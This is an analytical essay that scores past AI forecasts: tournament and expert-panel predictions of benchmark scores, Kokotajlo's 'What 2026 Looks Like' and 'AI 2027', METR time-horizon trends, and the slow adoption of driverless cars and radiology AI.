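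A bonus for being right in 2100 gives people little incentive today. For the shorter-range questions, the institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a scoring rule that, like Brier's, rewards honest probabilities. For the distant ones, it rewarded people for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Karger's evidence for this method is an experiment with 1,500 members of the public. People rewarded for matching superforecasters did about as well as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But that experiment used questions that resolved soon, and forecasters can match one another perfectly while all making the same mistake.

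Participants could also earn money by persuading others, yet few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more as the risk of an embarrassing score fell. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, so their short-range scores are a weak test of their long-range views.

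### The first answers

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public did much worse.

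On AI the two groups differed, and both expected less than happened. The table shows the probability each gave to the result that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from high school contests | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

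The experts gave each of the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. General improvement in language models contributed to all four, so odds of two or three to one in favor of the experts' view of AI are fairer than the roughly 65 to 1 that would follow if the results were independent.

The climate questions suggest discounting the experts' accuracy on AI further. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in each field may expect their own technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

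Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either of two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to easy questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

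Discussion during the tournament may have made one forecast worse. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, both groups ended up expecting the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. A commenter on the blog who had looked at the full report noted that the experts started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussion. Ajeya Cotra had assumed far faster growth in spending, and her spending forecasts turned out to be close.

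### LEAP and Todd's scoring

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a three-year series of monthly surveys. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as superforecasters, and the institute asks members of the public many of the same questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with the minute per country that Tetlock's forecasters spent in 1997.

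Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, including his own. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panelists forecast lower scores. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, which was also well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

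In June 2026, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Models may have been unable to reach 94% on the version the panelists had in mind. But the 40% score came before the correction and was already higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, so the forecasts were too low in any case.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued. He also misjudged how test scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the first more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later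 forecasts were more accurate.

By his count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A reader who expected what they predicted for the next six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many of them are for the end of 2026. As with the 2022 survey of researchers, scoring forecasts before they come due can identify only those that were too slow, but this can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath.

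### A year that forecasters mostly got right

Another group did much better over a similar period. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI helped write up the results from 421 respondents. The starting scores in the table include o3's, an OpenAI reasoning model whose results came out while the survey was getting under way.

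| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five forecasts were too low, though two of those were almost exact. The worst forecast was for Cybench, where respondents predicted a little over half of the actual rise in scores. Some of the few dozen who explained their answers had argued that the test was hard instead of extrapolating from its past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would imply skill at cyberattacks.

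The respondents did less well on questions they could not answer by extrapolating from test scores. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks to high. All three happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to measure skill, but the respondents also predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn.

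### Why the results differ

The AI Digest asked only about the year ahead, while the tournament's AI questions covered two or three years, and shorter forecasts are easier. That cannot be the whole explanation, because superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress over about one year. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best model's scores on two tests in June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU and about 13% on MATH, and thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual scores were 68% and 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH.

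The two groups of forecasters also differed. The AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of its respondents expected AI to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of 2025. Several months later, with more information, Todd gave 32% for the end of 2026, and most LEAP panelists gave less. Forecasts made later and for a later date should have been higher, so the difference came from who was answering, unless the panel's question gave a much lower starting score.

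Optimism about AI doesn't seem to have made forecasts more accurate. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than people who expected it later, but were slightly less accurate, by a margin that could be chance.

Knowledge of the trend explains more. Steinhardt's contest took place a few months after the release of MATH, when there was almost no history of scores to extend and the benchmark's creators had written that accuracy was rising very slowly. By 2025 a forecaster could look up several years of results on many tests. Steinhardt also improved with practice. When he forecast both scores again in mid-2022 for the following summer, the results fell well within his range.

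A simple trend line seems to have predicted AI's progress at forecasting better than superforecasters or experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the improvement in AI models' Brier scores on ForecastBench, about 0.016 a year, and projected that the models would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute judged that they probably had. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in a LEAP survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033.

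Good Judgment, the company that manages the superforecasters, disputes the result. It objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving but are compared with a human score from 2024. Beating a score is also harder than matching it, so the panel's dates could still prove right, though the evidence so far favors the trend line.

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend must still choose which one. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The best model at the start of the survey could complete tasks of 1.5 hours at that success rate. If that length doubled every seven months, the pace METR had estimated earlier, it would reach about 3.4 hours by 31 December. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5.

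The panel's answers thus continued the old trend almost perfectly, but that trend no longer held. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd, who dates this result to April, had forecast 6 hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

### From test scores to dates

The tournament's experts gave a median date of 2046 for "advanced AI", which the institute defined by a long list of abilities, and its superforecasters gave 2060. Someone in 2022 who trusted the two groups equally would have averaged these dates to 2053. Across the four AI results, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, which is a reason to trust the experts about 2.5 times as much. Weighting the dates that way gives 2050. Treating the four results as fully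 independent would give 2046, the same as the experts' median.

The calculation assumes that skill at forecasting test scores carries over to forecasting advanced AI. It also cannot produce a date earlier than the one the experts gave, although the experts too underestimated progress on some tests.

Some people accept that AI will keep doing well on tests but doubt that this brings human-level AI much closer. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. An important difference between them is how closely they think test scores track progress towards it. Higher scores than expected are strong evidence against the view that AI would stall, but weak evidence against Erdil's view. RE-Bench shows why the doubt is reasonable. Its seven tasks give quick feedback and involve little work in parallel,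 while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

Researchers could ask people how much weight they would put on such results before the results arrive, so that people cannot later decide that a surprising score meant nothing. METR (2025) tried this with the institute in a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, which asked how fast AI would progress, and how it would affect society, if AI systems reached various hypothetical scores.

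The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares LEAP participants' forecasts of how much AI will matter by 2040, made in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Participants used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver on which credit cards rank 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. The average expert's expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. It makes sense that superforecasters moved furthest, since they had underestimated progress most. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

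In the same survey, the median expert date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2050, and the median superforecaster date was 2047. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

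These dates assume that such a system arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80%, the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore passes 50% around 2057 rather than 2050.

Strictly, the question was when most LEAP panelists will *agree* that such a system exists. The institute had misreported an earlier question of this kind, in which panelists predicted the panel's own later judgement. After critics pointed out the error, it corrected its first report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

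The panel's answers about impact imply earlier dates. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank at level 9 or 10, alongside agriculture or above it, and superforecasters gave about 32%. Those levels are close to the definition of transformative AI, but the experts' 35% is well above the 20% chance they implied for artificial general intelligence by about the same year. Part of the gap may exist because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians. Some panelists may also think AI could transform the world while still failing in a few occupations. As with Katja Grace's surveys, the implied date depends on the question.

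People who publish AGI timelines have moved them in both directions. Of the forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, only Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Forecasters who expect fast progress to surprise them again next year should move their dates earlier now.

The errors on test scores justify an earlier date than the superforecasters gave in 2022, and more doubt about any forecast that assumes a slowdown. LEAP's panelists still seem to assume one. Their forecasts followed the seven-month trend to the end of 2026, but the median superforecaster expected AI to first complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, and the median expert in 2030. Continuing the same trend from the same starting point would give September 2027.

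## Two written scenarios scored: What 2026 Looks Like and AI 2027

The panels that forecast AI progress answered separate questions, each with its own scale and date. Daniel Kokotajlo has instead twice written a continuous story. His 2021 story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up well enough that people now cite it as a reason to take his later one, *AI 2027*, seriously. Many forecasters distrust stories, though, because each added detail makes the whole less likely to come true and few storytellers give probabilities.

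### A history of 2022 to 2026, written in 2021

Kokotajlo was working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, when he published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

In the story, companies turn large models into chatbots in 2022, and the hype peaks in 2023. In 2024 the models stop growing and the hype fades, while governments and political campaigns use AI for propaganda. In 2025 developers get better results by letting models run longer before they answer. By 2026 AI assistants do useful work and the stock market is booming, but world economic growth has not sped up. The internet has split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia, each with its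 own censorship.

Kokotajlo stopped there because he found the next year hard to write. In his unfinished draft, AI takes over in 2027. He later worried that readers who thought transformative AI was decades away had found the story plausible without noticing where it led.

### Claim by claim

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer (2025) found 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 in the scenario and graded them by Arb's rules. Of these, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or near misses, and 7 were wrong. The hit rate is 54% if the 9 count as wrong and 73% if they are left out. The share marked right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

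The other review is Kokotajlo's own. Collier (2026) went through the whole scenario with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. The table combines the two reviews.

| Subject | What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | By 2023 it repays training costs within about a year | OpenAI was earning over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
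| Largest training run | About 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 | One 2024 model, Grok-2, took about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Method | In 2025, models run longer and work in "bureaucracies" | Developers built reasoning models and teams of agents |
| Assistants | They finally become useful in 2026 | They did |
| Chatbot users | Hundreds of millions in 2026 | Billions, by Kokotajlo's count |
| Chip controls | The US and China are fighting over chips in 2024 | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
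| Chip supply | New factories ease the shortage in 2024 | The factories ran late and the shortage got worse |
| *Diplomacy*, a game of negotiation | AI matches human experts in 2025 | An AI called Cicero did so in 2022, against people who did not know it was an AI |
| Propaganda | AI makes it much more effective from 2024 | Far less than Kokotajlo feared |
| Internet | It splits into ideological territories by 2026 | It did not |

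Spicer thought that the technical claims did better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda and was probably wrong about political persuasion. He is still unsure how much effect propaganda has had, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

Kokotajlo also got some technical forecasts wrong. He thought developers would produce agents by training language models on games, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. He had also not worked out how much computing an AI would need to process the images in a video game.

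Spicer's grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was about to publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Some of the claims, such as "The hype is building", would fail Luu's test for vagueness. Spicer also counted the claim that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive hits, but Collier listed it among the things that did not happen.

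### Why this story did well

Kokotajlo looked one to five years ahead, while Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein often looked 30 years or more ahead. He also built the story on measured trends. He took his figures for computing costs and algorithmic progress from Ajeya Cotra's report, adjusted them to be about 50% faster, and described the story as adding detail to them. He told Collier that, for the rest, he asked what the obvious next step was with existing technology.

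Some of the trends Kokotajlo projected were inaccurate. He expected better algorithms to cut the computation needed to train a model tenfold between 2020 and 2025, an efficiency gain of about 58% a year, but the actual rate was much higher. He got the order of events right, from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves to agents, and thinks he was partly lucky with the exact years.

His political claims also continued a trend. He recalls that in 2021 many technology companies openly sided with the left and moderated posts accordingly. He assumed that they would soon use AI to do this and that conservatives would build their own internet in response. Instead the companies moderated less, and some switched sides. His mistaken forecasts of propaganda, censorship and a divided internet all depended partly on that assumption, so they were not separate errors. His correct technical forecasts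 also share causes.

### The scenarios nobody scored

Kokotajlo challenged anyone who later used his errors against him to produce an equally detailed but more accurate scenario that they had written in 2021. That is a fair demand of a critic, but it does not show how surprising his success was. He wrote the story for a workshop and hoped to inspire a collection of such stories. Nobody appears to have counted the AI scenarios people wrote around then or scored them as a group. Spicer scored this one because it was well known.

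The number of people who wrote such scenarios is missing, and it matters a great deal. Suppose a scenario by someone with no special skill had a 5% chance of looking this good. The chance that at least one would look this good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if 20 such people each wrote one, and about 10% if only two did.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) makes the problem worse by comparing the scenario's success with the superforecasters' poor forecast for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The scenario is one of the best-known stories by an individual, while the superforecasters' forecast is the typical answer from a group. Other bullish forecasts failed. Kokotajlo mentions that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected artificial general intelligence by now, though Kokotajlo thinks people who expected this are a small minority compared with those who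 dismissed it.

*AI 2027* avoids most of this problem because Kokotajlo and his co-authors made many checkable claims in it and many people were following it before the results came in.

### *AI 2027* and the pace multiplier

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, and the project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents are unreliable in 2025, automate coding in 2027 and lead to superintelligence, AI far better than any human, by the end of that year. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted a scenario they found realistic, and hoped a story would feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument.

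In February 2026 the AI 2027 team graded its claims about 2025 and concluded that most of the qualitative claims were on schedule and that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). A preliminary update in July raised that estimate to about 75%.

A pace of 65% is a ratio of two lengths of time:

pace = (time the scenario takes to reach a level) ÷ (time the world takes to reach it)

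For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company is worth $500 billion in June, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, six months after publication, so the pace was 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. If the scenario's date means the end of June, the pace is closer to 0.5. Over such a short period, a few weeks can change the result a lot.

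The overall figure also depends on how the graders combine the measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%, but they consider this a worse guide. The blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects test scores and data centre construction. Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up the companies' own programmers, was only 17% of the level in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo say uplift fell short mainly because they had overestimated it at the start.

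If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, its dates would move later in proportion. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. Dividing 32 by 0.65 gives 49 months, which would move that date to around May 2029. At the July figure of 75%, the same calculation gives late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters moved the 65% estimate to mid-2030.

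### How a time horizon becomes a trend

*AI 2027* received two scores on its best-known measure, the length of coding tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, because the team had drawn the published curve wrongly. That length was growing at 1.04 times the pace the team had intended to forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace they published. Readers in April 2025 saw only the wrong curve, which supports using 0.66 for the published forecast.

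The measure comes from METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each AI model the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long a task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. If *β* is 1, the 80% time horizon is a quarter of *h*.

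The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works. A model with a two-hour horizon may always complete some two-hour tasks and always fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

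Researchers fit a doubling time by plotting the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and drawing a straight line through the points. If the line rises by *b* doublings a month, the doubling time is 1/*b* months. METR's 2025 estimate was seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth in the horizon each year.

The estimated doubling time of METR's time horizons depends on which models the trend line includes. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR had noted signs of a faster pace in its first report, but the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six models supported it. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, and the estimate of recent growth rose to about tenfold a year.

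Progress has therefore run well ahead of the trend published in 2025. Cotra calculated that the old trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update added much longer tasks, and Williams cites it as evidence that the horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 7, and a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 32.

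A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the older part of the trend look more impressive than it was. This does not explain the recent growth, since GPT-5's time horizon was already over two hours in August 2025.

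### From a trend to a date

In their timeline model, Kokotajlo and Lifland extended METR's time-horizon trend to an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. The main criticism is that nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would have, or whether the doublings will keep getting faster. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that these are "huge weaknesses". METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. A benchmark horizon may also overstate what AI can do at work, as Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on OpenAI and Google.

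A simple calculation shows how much these choices matter. It starts from the 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours that METR published in May 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. The last column assumes the doubling time starts at four months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling.

| 80% horizon needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doublings getting faster |
|---|---|---|---|
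| One working month | September 2029 | April 2028 | November 2027 |
| One working year | October 2031 | June 2029 | June 2028 |
| Three working years | September 2032 | January 2030 | August 2028 |

The dates span nearly five years. In the last column, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so even an extremely demanding requirement would be met by September 2029. Assuming that kind of curve largely determines the forecast date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because a new model had impressed him.

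Lifland and colleagues replied in August by adding two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue, and found that all three gave similar dates. The uplift method is the easiest to check. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled the speed of coding at the leading companies, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

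This is a better argument than extending the horizon alone, because it is clearer what uplift an Automated Coder would need. But today's uplift is disputed. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part in the study. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029. The agreement between the three methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them.

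In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they had been too cautious. They interpreted METR's report on Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which *AI 2027* had placed five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect that AI will be good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to its whole human research staff. The update relies heavily on that one report, which outsiders cannot fully check.

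### Whether the success will carry over to politics

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people like Kokotajlo earned their reputation when the future of AI was mostly a technical question. They took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously when others thought the results sounded like science fiction. Now the future of AI depends more on questions that graphs can't answer, such as whether the US and China will negotiate or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash. Nardo adds that *AI 2027* has the same weakness as *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical claims are roughly on track, but in the scenario China brings its AI labs together by mid-2026, while in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

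The evidence supports this, but it is thin. The political misses in What 2026 Looks Like partly share one cause, and the Chinese labs add another. Kokotajlo also got some social and economic claims right, including those about revenue and the lack of any visible effect on world growth. Still, the two scenarios show the same pattern as Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, who also did worse when a prediction depended on how people would behave.

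Nardo's claim that the forecasts are also getting less precise is less convincing. *What 2026 looks like* told a single story, while the team now publishes wide ranges of dates even though it is looking less far ahead. But the single story came without probabilities, so it looked more precise partly because of how it was presented. Kokotajlo has another explanation, which is that *AI 2027* is harder to get right because it covers fewer years but more technological change, including AI that learns continuously and AI that speeds up its own development.

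Lifland and colleagues state that their forecasts assume AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Predicting when the AI they forecast will actually arrive also requires estimating how likely governments or companies are to slow the work down, and both scenarios have done worst on political questions of this kind.

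## Forecasts of what AI can do and of how it is used

Kokotajlo's scenarios did better on technology than on politics, and Muehlhauser noticed a similar split in much older forecasts. In *Futurism's Track Record* he writes that educated opinion almost always underestimates what will become technically possible. Futurists judged this far better, as long as they respected known physics, though they often expected advances too soon. But they showed little ability to foresee a technology's long-term social effects or which working prototypes would become products that people bought.

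Muehlhauser was giving impressions from his reading, but they fit the counts, in which Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein all had higher hit rates on technology alone. A reader of the post offered airships as an example. People first wrote about them in the late 17th century, and many writers imagined them capturing cities and sinking navies. The first one flew in the mid-19th century, but weak frames and wind drag made airships useless for nearly everything those writers had in mind.

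Patrick Dixon, one of the futurists Luu scored, made a similar mistake when he expected cheaper phone lines to lead homes to have a great many of them by 2005. Lines did get cheaper, but households wanted calls and data, and broadband and mobile phones soon supplied both with one line or none. The price trend was no evidence for Dixon's assumption that people would meet a growing need by buying more of the same product.

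A forecast that AI will do a job because it can do a task depends on an extra assumption. Driverless cars and radiology are the two AI cases in which such forecasts are old enough to check.

### Driverless cars

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google (2012): ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
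| Ford (2016): a fully autonomous car in commercial ride services, in high volume | 2021 | Argo AI, which Ford funded to build the system, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft (2016): most Lyft rides will be in autonomous cars | 2021 | Human drivers still gave almost all of them |
| Elon Musk of Tesla (2019): more than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla had none in service |

These forecasts came from companies that wanted to attract investors, and people still quote them because they failed, so they don't show how well disinterested forecasters would have done. Brin's is close to a pure capability forecast, and it came true three years late. Zimmer's and Musk's are adoption forecasts, and neither had come true by 2026.

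Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. On 1 September 2026 Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. It then operated in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, or 13 metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* Six weeks later, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and hail a ride. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California that September, 50% more than a year earlier.

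Waymo's cars still account for only about 0.04% of driving in California. They covered 33.3 million miles there from July to September, while all the vehicles in the state cover roughly 80 billion in a quarter. The cars carried no passenger for nearly half of those 33.3 million miles.

Reliability was the main thing that held the cars back. Google's cars could already drive long distances in 2012, but with a person at the wheel to take over, and a taxi that needs a driver even once a day saves no money. Waymo still relies on people, but they work remotely. They helped its cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about once every 200 miles. One remote worker can look after many cars, so Waymo can run the service even though its cars can't handle every rare situation alone. Reliability is also improving. Collisions fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which California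 has published comparable figures.

Regulation explains little of the late start. Arizona welcomed self-driving cars from 2015, but Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the public there until 2020. Since then, regulation has had more effect on where the cars can go. California approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties only in August 2026. Regulators also respond to failures of reliability. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

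Liability seems to have mattered less, probably because one company owns the cars, runs the service and is responsible for crashes. Demand is harder to judge. Tens of thousands of people had signed up before Waymo opened in its three newest cities, but in California its miles rose 18% from the second quarter to the third while its rides fell 3%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas, or that cars may have been badly spread out after Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months.

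### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, recalls that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than people within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about capability, but the advice makes sense only if hospitals would also soon need fewer radiologists, which is a forecast about adoption.

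Hinton's adoption forecast failed. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the United States had 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an economist's estimate of about 10% growth over the past ten years, and reports average pay of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Training takes five or six years after medical school, so a doctor who started in 2016 despite Hinton's forecast would have qualified during a shortage.

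Only 25 AI products for radiology were on the US market in 2016, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). By the end of 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,094, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. But authorised tools aren't necessarily used. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those trying AI reported a high degree of success.

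Hinton was partly right about capability. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about timing but not direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* also reports that AI now matches or exceeds doctors' performance. But Works in Progress notes that most models look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work.

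The models are also less reliable outside their tests. Their performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data they were not trained on. Of the models authorised in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

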